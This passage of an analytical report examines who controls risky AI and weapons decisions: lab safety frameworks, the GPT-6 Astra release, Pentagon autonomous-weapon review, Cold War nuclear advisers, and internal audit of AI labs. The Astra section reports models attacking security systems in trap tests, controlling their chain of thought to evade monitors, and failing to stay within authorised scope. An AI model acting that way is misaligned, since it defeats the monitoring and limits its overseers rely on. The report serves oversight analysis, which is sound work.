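5. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the decision and accepts the remaining risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group is expert but not independent. Leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and can decide without it. The framework says the group cannot "filibuster". This rule mostly helps a leader who does not want to wait for the group, because urgent risks, where a stalled committee could delay a fix, already have a separate fast track.

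The board becomes involved at the end, and this version does not require its approval before a release. If the directors do nothing, the leader's decision stands. The agreement with California's attorney general six months later was stronger, because it provided for the committee to have a right of approval. An assessor should find out which of the two arrangements OpenAI's staff follow in practice.

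At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI also writes that standard. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the framework and its leadership decides on them, so the people who want to resume work also set the conditions for resuming it.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation.

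### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require two people to make the final decision. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer both received the test results and decided together. Before release, they had to send their decision and the supporting reports to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, though the trust had no vote. The policy did not establish whether the officer's job was to run the process or to challenge it, so the officer's independence was unclear.

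Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped Anthropic's best-known promise, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for the change is that if a careful lab pauses while its rivals continue, a less careful one may develop the same dangerous capability anyway. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has similarly warned that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if competitors use weaker safeguards. Some researchers object to making safety standards depend on rivals, because each company that relaxes its safeguards gives the others a reason to relax theirs. The new condition also removes the promise in a close race, when a leader feels the most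 pressure to cut corners. Anthropic gave up something valuable if other labs would follow a pause, but if they wouldn't, it would probably have broken the promise anyway.

Anthropic did publish extensive reasons for the change. OpenAI also has an escape clause, though a narrower one. It may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it must announce this publicly and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also commits OpenAI to keeping its own safeguards "more protective" even then.

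Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Version 3.0 covers more risks than rival labs' frameworks, including harmful manipulation and models that pursue goals of their own, but it is much vaguer about who decides. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes an earlier version that named three internal councils as possible approvers, including an AGI Safety Council. Version 3.0 replaced their names with an "appropriate governance function". The councils may still make these decisions, but outsiders can no longer hold a particular one responsible.

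### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied its gates to Astra in August 2026. After a few days of evaluations, the company concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

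OpenAI paused RL training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. On 18 August it was still holding back its largest planned RL run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. It restarted that run on 28 August, once it had new security requirements in place.

It is debatable whether this amounted to the halt the framework requires. Some training and testing of Astra continued throughout, under the strictest controls. The framework has no rule for a model that might be Critical, although it urges extreme caution with any model forecast to reach that level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model did so, but on 18 August it still described the update as future work. OpenAI may have counted its August controls as the missing Critical standard, or it may have thought the halt applied only once a model was confirmed to be Critical. Either reading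 is defensible, but the rule left the company to choose between them during a commercially important project.

On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

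The same announcement declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Outsiders had known for over three weeks that the finding was possible, but they had no time to question the safeguards between its confirmation and the decision to release Astra. Astra was released two days later, with its advanced cyber abilities initially limited to a small group of testers.

The evidence at that point was mixed. OpenAI had set traps to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and could sometimes evade them when told to. Somebody weighed the better behaviour against the weaker monitoring and accepted the remaining risk.

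OpenAI's announcements do not identify that person. They attribute every step to "we", from the first pause to the release. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have made a recommendation and Altman, or someone he designated, should have decided. Kolter's committee has delayed models before, but the announcements do not mention any role for it in this case. If the committee imposed the August pause, OpenAI has a review point that can hold against its leader's wishes, but if Altman chose to pause, he could have ended it whenever he liked.

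On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for doing so, which is a good reason to repeat the review for every new version. The episode is also the best evidence so far that test results can stop a valuable launch at OpenAI. To learn whether the formal process stopped this one, an assessor would need the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, its date, and the date on which Altman or the committee acted.

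### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The first step in OpenAI's process depends on the people who run the tests. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that, at the end of July, OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report, then added OpenAI's denial on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then.

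Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks, but they disagree partly about whether that still counts as a team. The work had been spreading across teams for some time. OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, made the Preparedness team responsible for testing, forecasting and regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group. By April 2025 the head of Preparedness had moved to another job, and a spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that several teams shared the work (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*).

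There are good reasons to split such a team. Specialists who sit beside the engineers may spot problems sooner, and a central unit's warnings can end up being ignored. But separate specialists could miss a danger that combines their subjects, such as a model that is good at both hacking and hiding it. They may also find it harder to report bad news about a product their colleagues are about to launch. TNW reports that OpenAI folded its safety work back into research in July. If Jain's superior is responsible for finishing models, the testers are less independent than the reporting line to a head of safety suggests.

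### Asking for a safety case

Thresholds leave a gap because work usually continues when test results are inconclusive. Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used them for years, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using them for decisions to develop a model as well as to deploy it.

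Such an argument usually rests on one of three claims: that the model cannot do the harm, that controls would prevent it, or that the model would not attempt it. Identifying which claim the argument relies on helps a reviewer decide which evidence to challenge first. For example, once OpenAI had found that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, it could no longer claim that the model was unable to do serious damage. The claim about controls relied partly on monitors that Astra could sometimes evade. The argument therefore depended more on the claim that Astra would not attempt harm, and so on tests like the traps, which are less reliable the more often Astra recognises them.

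Before a training run, the developer cannot test what the finished model can do or how it will behave, but reviewers can inspect how well the training computers are isolated, who watches the alarms and who can switch off the run. A safety case made before the run should therefore concentrate on containment and name the results that would invalidate it partway through, such as a hacking score well above the forecast. OpenAI's decision to pause its largest RL run had some of these features, because the company gathered evidence from smaller runs before it proceeded. However, its announcement covers the restart in a single sentence and gives no argument that an outsider could check.

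The developer writes the case and wants approval, so a persuasive document proves little by itself. Reviewers should appoint someone to argue against approval and give that person the same access to the evidence.

### What framework scores can tell an overseer

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, is the most detailed attempt to grade these documents. The researchers drew 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each developer from 0% to 100% on every criterion, checked one another's scores, and published their reasons for all 780.

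Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the best practice and the median was widest in governance, where the scores were 75% and 20%. Improving governance does not require a scientific breakthrough, so most developers could improve quickly by adopting their competitors' practices.

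| Developer | Board risk committee | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 50% |

OpenAI's two scores reflect a framework that gives a board committee real authority but no internal audit unit to check the reports it receives. Anthropic lost marks for having no designated risk committee, though its board now has one. The study also graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, before the company dropped its promise to pause.

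The researchers acknowledge that grading documents has limits, since a company may not follow its own framework. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the safety documentation its framework had promised. The researchers also checked whether a threshold existed but not whether it was low enough to catch anything dangerous. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers disclose this, but it is still a reason to treat G42's score with some caution.

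The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, assesses more than companies' documents. The edition that the SaferAI researchers describe uses 33 indicators across six areas. It rates Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20% because Meta's framework makes firmer commitments. An overseer can use SaferAI's scores to find missing commitments and the index for a broader view of conduct. Neither is a substitute for asking the company for a list of the times its reviewers have refused to let work proceed.

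### Signs of a weak gate

The clearest warning sign is a threshold that changes when a model reaches it. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded those for cyber capabilities, and the final framework in August left them out. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for models that accelerated AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 pace. The third refers only to "substantially accelerating" it from historical rates. Companies sometimes learn that a threshold was badly chosen, so a change does not prove bad faith. But a careful company would publish its reasons and apply the old threshold to any model already in testing.

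When a lab revises its framework, weaker verbs are easy to miss. xAI's February draft committed the company to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but under the August version it "may" do so. An assessor should compare each new version with the old one line by line and ask about every change from "will" to "may".

A company can also avoid a required review by deciding that it does not apply. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. According to Obsolete, OpenAI had earlier released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing a report in which it described the tool as a frontier model. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, which leadership appoints, decides doubtful cases. Someone outside the project should check a sample of the models that skipped review.

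The time reviewers have before a launch is another good indicator, because those who get the final results only a few days beforehand can do little except approve it. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. OpenAI replied that its practices remained "really rigorous", and faster automated tests could explain some of the difference. An assessor can check how long reviewers had between receiving the final results and the launch, and whether the company had already announced the launch date.

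## Senior review in military and government programmes

At most AI labs, the people who approve a risky step work for the leader who wants to take it. Military programmes often send such decisions to higher officials outside the programme's own chain of management, a practice called senior review or command-level review. The fullest public example involving AI is Directive 3000.09, the autonomous weapons policy of the US Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The department issued the directive in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023.

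### Which weapons need approval

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such a weapon still counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected, so a missile that homes in on a chosen ship is semi-autonomous.

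The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without defining "appropriate". Autonomous weapons need senior review, but these types are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to act autonomously;
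- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at equipment;
- similar weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, an exemption that the department added in 2023;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or anything that is not a weapon system. An AI agent that breaks into an enemy's network therefore needs no approval under it, although OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be most dangerous in hacking. Software that only recommends targets to an officer probably needs no approval either.

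The first exemption depends on what the department intends a weapon to do. According to Just Security, some weapons that can operate fully autonomously enter service as semi-autonomous solely because of doctrine and policy. Commanders need approval to use them autonomously, but this safeguard is an order, which is easier to change than a weapon's design.

### The two approvals

Three officials must each approve a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again before fielding, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

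A hypothetical Army drone circles over a battlefield and attacks any air-defence radar it recognises. Before formal development, the Army must convince the reviewers that the design lets commanders exercise judgment and keeps attacks within set limits of time and area. If the drone cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or request operator input. The design must also account for risks to anything that is not a target and make failures and tampering unlikely. In addition, the Army needs a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

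Before the Army can field the drone, the reviewers need results from tests in realistic conditions, including an enemy trying to fool it. The Army has to show that trained operators understand the controls and can switch functions off, and that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it misbehaves. The Army also needs a monitoring system and a completed legal review. The directive limits unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" without giving a number, so the reviewers have much the same freedom as a lab that sets no pass mark for its safeguards.

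If the Army later wanted the drone to attack trucks as well, or to work over a city, it would probably need both approvals again. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures triggers a new review. AI labs could usefully copy this rule because it covers changes in how people use a system as well as changes to the system itself.

A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and other officials helps the reviewers, who don't examine the drone themselves. Michael Horowitz, who then oversaw the policy, told Breaking Defense that the group would "put the paper package together". This is better than relying on the programme's own summary, but every member works for the government.

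Early laboratory work needs no approval. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes Horowitz stressing that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes field experiments. This makes it easier for researchers to try out ideas, but a programme may have a working prototype and influential supporters before anyone senior reviews it.

### Waivers and missing refusals

Any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define "urgent" or say when a waiver expires. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a loophole. There is a good argument for a waiver, since soldiers under attack may need a weapon before the paperwork is ready, but that argument would also support one that expires after six months and leads to a full review.

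Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of waivers, which AGORA lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Notification helps legislators ask questions but doesn't require their consent.

Human Rights Watch also cites a department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the directive was issued, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. This may have an innocent explanation, since Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that even the most advanced autonomous weapons were still experimental. Programmes may also have designed their weapons to fit the exemptions. Whether that would be a success depends on whether it made the weapons safer or only changed their labels.

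### The order to rewrite the directive

The directive is internal policy, so the executive branch can change it without a vote in Congress. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered yearly reviews afterwards. No revised text seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 rules may still apply, but anyone relying on them should check.

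There are good reasons to update rules that predate today's AI agents. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. But the memorandum also criticises earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". Senator Ruben Gallego feared that a rapid rewrite would weaken testing and human judgment. In a 2026 letter to Hegseth, he raised the risks to American troops and allies and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, according to his office.

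The proposed *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would write requirements for review and verification into law, so a secretary could not remove them unilaterally. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. It also recounts the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models.

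A memo on counter-drone systems that Hegseth signed on 28 September suggests what faster review could look like. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force. If an approver has not replied after 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. These rules make sense for troops facing drone attacks, and written reasons are good practice. But if only refusals require a signed explanation, busy officials have a reason to approve requests.

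### Testers, inspectors and Congress

Senior reviewers need test results from people with no stake in whether the weapon passes. In 1983, Congress created an operational testing office inside the Defense Department to provide them. Its director approves test plans for major programmes and judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The director cannot veto a weapon, but a critical report gives Congress grounds to withhold money.

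In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. In his memo, he projected savings of $300 million a year and promised more lethal and efficient forces. Staffing later partly recovered.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the testing office would struggle to oversee tests effectively if the shortages continued. According to Legis1, 173 weapon programmes were affected. Remaining staff had to take on more programmes, some in areas they did not know well. If they don't have time to find a fault, a senior reviewer can't refuse the weapon because of it. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls" (Breaking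 Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026)).

The department's Responsible AI Division was short of people too. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete that April. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten AI projects, in which three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is a small sample. Hegseth has argued that moving too slowly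 is a greater danger to national security than imperfectly aligned AI.

Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct from inside the government. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand records that are closed to the public, but the defence secretary can block an audit that touches on sensitive plans or intelligence. The president can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen others. A federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful that September because Congress had not received the required notice, but did not reinstate the officials.

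Congressional committees can stop a programme by refusing to fund it, but their staff have far more to read than they can check. The number of reports that the department must send to Congress rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to Fortune (2026). The article quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, on using AI to cut the time to draft a report from 200 hours to five. He is also one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons before formal development. Faster drafting is welcome if somebody who knows the programme checks the result, but a committee can't tell from a polished report whether anyone did.

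### How secrecy reduces the number of objectors

Military secrecy is better justified than most corporate secrecy, since an enemy who knows how a weapon chooses targets can learn to evade it. But secrecy also limits who can object. For some of the most secret programmes, the department may brief only the chair and the senior opposition member of each relevant committee. These members may have nobody with technical knowledge to consult, and they cannot take a concern to the press.

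Officials can also restrict documents that are not classified. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revised text describes possible systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The latest public edition dates from 2018, so outside lawyers and engineers cannot check that assurance against the revised text.

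### The atomic bomb programme

General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, in September 1942. He controlled its money, factories and security, and chose the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to direct the laboratory at Los Alamos. Security officers distrusted Oppenheimer because of his links to Communists, but in July 1943 Groves ordered them to clear him, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". Oppenheimer had enough bargaining power to get Groves to drop a plan to put the scientists in uniform. He also held weekly meetings where they could discuss one another's work, though Groves wanted them to know only what their own jobs required.

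Groves answered to the Military Policy Committee, whose members were the engineer Vannevar Bush (with the chemist James Conant as his deputy), an admiral and a general. The committee was well informed and scientifically competent, and it had direct access to President Roosevelt. When it hesitated over Oppenheimer's appointment, Groves asked the members to suggest a better candidate, and after several weeks they had none.

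The committee also wanted the bomb as quickly as possible. It could tell if Groves was failing, but nobody had given it the job of asking whether the project should continue once Germany no longer seemed likely to build a bomb. Outsiders could not question the project either. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating wartime spending, enquired about a huge plant in Washington state. The secretary of war asked him to leave it alone, and he did. Truman still knew almost nothing about the bomb when he became president in April 1945, four months before he used it.

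### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the war, Congress gave the new Atomic Energy Commission a General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers, with Oppenheimer as its first chairman. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and the commission asked the committee whether to begin a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. Eight of the nine members met that October and unanimously advised against it.

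The committee gave a concerted effort to build the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of success within five years. Six members, including Oppenheimer, opposed ever building it and warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide". The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in renouncing the weapon. The committee also recommended making more atomic bombs.

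The commissioners split three to two against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman then consulted the secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman. They met him on 31 January 1950 for about seven minutes, and he announced that day that work on the bomb would continue. The United States tested a full-scale device in November 1952, after physicists had found a much better design.

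The General Advisory Committee had information, competence and a good deal of independence, but no authority. Truman was free to reject its advice, and as an elected president he had a better claim than eight scientists to decide what risks the country should take. He may also have been right. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. The process was still poor, because secrecy excluded most of the scientists, legislators and voters who might have supported the committee. Advisers without authority need a right to a written reply, and enough time for someone to read their advice before the decision.

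### The hearing that ended Oppenheimer's clearance

Oppenheimer kept his security clearance after losing the argument over the hydrogen bomb, and he chaired the committee until 1952. The commission suspended his clearance in December 1953, when it was led by Lewis Strauss, who supported the bomb. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's old Communist associations, but one was that he had opposed the bomb and slowed work on it.

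A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. His lawyers could not see all the evidence, and the FBI listened to his conversations with them. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "disturbing". The commission agreed by four to one in June, a day before his consultancy would have expired. The majority said it was not punishing him for his opinions and cited his associations and "defects" of character. He had admitted that he lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But the commission had known most of this when it cleared him in 1947. In 2022 the US energy secretary vacated the decision because the process had been unfair.

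Oppenheimer could still advise the government after it rejected his advice, but once it removed his clearance he could not take part in any later secret debate. Other scientists also saw that unwelcome advice could be used as evidence against them. Nobody can measure how many kept quiet as a result, though hundreds at Los Alamos protested. An organisation can protect its advisers by letting someone who had no stake in the argument decide whether they keep their access, and by barring the use of their advice as evidence of disloyalty. Even members of a committee with a veto would need that protection, because they could lose their clearances too.

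### Senior review compared with a company board

| Condition | Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | Company board |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A package from several offices, with mandatory tests and a legal review | Papers from managers, and whatever else directors insist on |
| Competence | Full-time officials with specialist staff, when the posts are filled | Part-time directors, only some of whom understand AI |
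| Independence | Outside the programme, but within the secretary's chain of command | Outside management in principle, though founders may choose directors |
| Authority | Any of three officials can refuse; the deputy secretary can waive the review | Can forbid a launch or dismiss the leader, if staff and investors accept it |

Senior review works best when the pressure to approve a weapon comes from someone below the reviewers, such as a programme manager who is behind schedule. It is much weaker when the defence secretary wants the weapon, because all the reviewers work under him. Similarly, a lab that copied the directive by having three vice-presidents approve each training run would gain a check on its head of research but almost none on its chief executive. A board exists to check the chief executive, but it seldom knows enough about a particular model to judge it. The lab would also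 need a board committee that could uphold a vice-president's refusal after the chief executive had overruled it.

### Signs that review has become a formality

An assessor should ask how many requests the reviewers have received, refused, sent back for changes and waived. A lack of refusals, like a board's unused powers, does not prove that oversight is weak, but a strict reviewer's files should include designs that changed after the reviewer asked questions. If there are neither refusals nor changes, the reviewers are probably approving requests without examining them.

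It also matters whether the approval came before the main contract or the public announcement. If it came after, a refusal would have meant writing off the money or embarrassing a superior. The Pentagon's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command creates this kind of pressure. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should begin operating by October 2027 and that the project's two leaders answer directly to Hegseth. The Army wants some autonomous weapons in service by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. An under secretary who refused to approve one of them would disrupt a timetable set by the secretary's own project.

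It is also a bad sign when the people who want a system take over its testing. A Senate committee's defence bill would give a similar new command its own operational test authority, according to the National Law Review. The central testing office could still check the command's work, but only if it had enough staff.

Finally, an assessor should look at the systems that never reached the reviewers. Directive 3000.09 calls for a written record whenever officials decide that a weapon is exempt from review, before formal development and again before fielding. As with AI models that skip a review, an outsider should check a sample of the exempt weapons and ask an engineer what each could do if its operator stopped choosing the targets.

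## Getting facts that the project's leader does not control

Directors and senior reviewers can object to a problem only if they hear about it, and most of what they hear comes from people who work for the leader. At OpenAI, for example, company leadership briefs the Safety and Security Committee on safety evaluations for major releases, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. Managers know the work best, so their briefings are a sensible place to start, but a committee with no other source can't tell what the managers left out or didn't know.

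### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies divide the handling of risk among three groups, which they call lines of defence.

The first line is the people who do the work, which in an AI lab means the researchers and engineers who train, test and run the models, along with their managers. They must follow the rules and fix what goes wrong, and they report through the head of research to the chief executive.

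The second line manages the risks of that work. It includes the safety, security and compliance staff who write the rules, watch for breaches and challenge the researchers. They usually report to the chief executive through a senior executive. OpenAI's Preparedness team did this kind of work, and the company denies having disbanded it.

The third line is internal audit. Auditors check whether the researchers and the risk staff do what they say they do, and they report to the board, normally through one of its committees. They don't write safety rules or approve releases, because they would then have to audit their own decisions.

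Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, applied this model to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) and argued for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Developers' low scores for internal audit in SaferAI's study suggest that they have been slow to adopt it.

### Why it matters who receives the audit

Suppose that three weeks before a lab plans to launch a model, its auditors find that nobody answered a quarter of the overnight security alerts during the training run. If the head of audit reports to the chief executive, the chief executive sets the head of audit's pay and reads the draft report before the board does. He might ask for more evidence, which would take a month to gather, or suggest changing the finding's rating from "critical" to "moderate". Neither request is improper in itself, but the board may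 never learn that he made it.

If the head of audit reports to the board, the directors and the chief executive get the draft audit report at the same time. The chief executive can still dispute a finding, but the directors see both the finding and the reply. The directors also appoint and pay the head of audit and approve the year's audit plan, so the chief executive can't steer auditors away from an awkward project. A manager who refuses to hand over records has to explain the refusal to the directors.

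In practice, the chief executive's office often handles the audit team's payroll and expenses. This does little harm as long as the office can't cut the team's budget.

A new reporting line achieves less when the leader dominates the board. Meta's directors would get better facts, but Mark Zuckerberg could still replace them. OpenAI's two boards share many members, so auditors there should probably report to the Safety and Security Committee, whose chair is not on the company's board.

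### What auditors would examine

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (December 2025), Francesca Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels at which auditors could work.

| Level | What auditors check | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reveal a model's real abilities and whether its safeguards hold under attack | Quickly | High | Stolen weights |
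| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response | More slowly | Medium | How dangerous the model is |
| Governance | Who decides, who hears about problems and whether managers follow the safety framework | Slowest | Low | Technical controls that don't work |

Governance audits are cheap because auditors mostly interview people and read documents, but this also makes it easy to pass them with good paperwork alone. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident policies but left known software flaws unpatched, which attackers exploited in 2017. A lab with little money for audits should probably add system checks before it pays for more governance reviews.

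The lab also has to decide whether employees or an outside firm should do the auditing. Employees know the lab well and can read secret material without taking it outside, but outsiders may suspect them of being too lenient. Auditors who come from a safety team also need a cooling-off period before they examine controls they helped design. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it has to receive sensitive data and may be selling the lab other services. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent in-house head of audit who brings in specialists for particular jobs. A lab can also change its arrangement later. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all its internal auditing in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

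Professional standards expect auditors to have unrestricted access to records, systems and staff. In an AI lab, that could include the model's weights, which are dangerous to copy. Auditors can do useful work with less access. Organisation charts and board minutes are enough to show who should make decisions, and written procedures show how a control is supposed to work. To find out whether the control does work, auditors need interviews, incident records and technical logs. They can read the most sensitive of these in a secure room or during short, monitored sessions. The evaluation group Apollo Research, for instance, had time-limited access to two OpenAI models' internal reasoning when it studied deceptive behaviour. If auditors can't get the evidence, they should offer only "limited assurance" and explain why.

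The last choice is how often to audit. High-risk areas usually get a yearly audit, but leading developers release a major model about every 110 days, so roughly three releases could pass between audits. Quarterly audits would keep up better, but they would take a lot of time from the safety staff whose work the auditors want to check. The paper's compromise is a yearly audit of governance, more frequent audits of fast-changing risks, and continuous automated checks. After an incident, a rapid review could report within six to eight weeks. The board should also revise the audit plan during the year, which costs much less than extra audits.

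These recommendations are reasoned judgments based on other industries. Frontier labs have done too little auditing of this kind for anyone to measure whether it prevents harm. Schuett foresaw several obstacles, including keeping auditors independent in a fast-moving company led by its founders. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds some pressure by requiring companies that sign it to make the board or a similar body responsible for assurance about their risk controls, though the companies can still choose who carries out the checks.

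### How many runs to check

Auditors can't read every log, so they take samples. Suppose a share *p* of a lab's runs breaks a rule, and auditors check *n* runs at random. Each run is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them are clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of runs break the rule, auditors who check 100 runs have a 63% chance of finding a violation, and auditors who check 300 have a 95% chance. If only 0.1% of runs break it, they need to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Auditors can estimate the number of checks needed for a 95% chance by dividing 3 by the share of violations they want to be able to detect.

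Finding no violations in a sample of 300 runs is good evidence that fewer than 1% of all runs break the rule, but not that none do. If 3,000 of a lab's million runs broke the rule, a sample of 300 would still have a 41% chance of containing no violations.

The calculation also assumes that checkers recognise every violation they see. If they notice only one in ten, a true rate of 1% appears to be 0.1%, and 300 checks have only a 26% chance of finding any. Extra checks would not help if the violations left no trace in the logs, or if a manager had left those runs off the list. Auditors should therefore take the list of runs from the computing system's records and draw the sample themselves.

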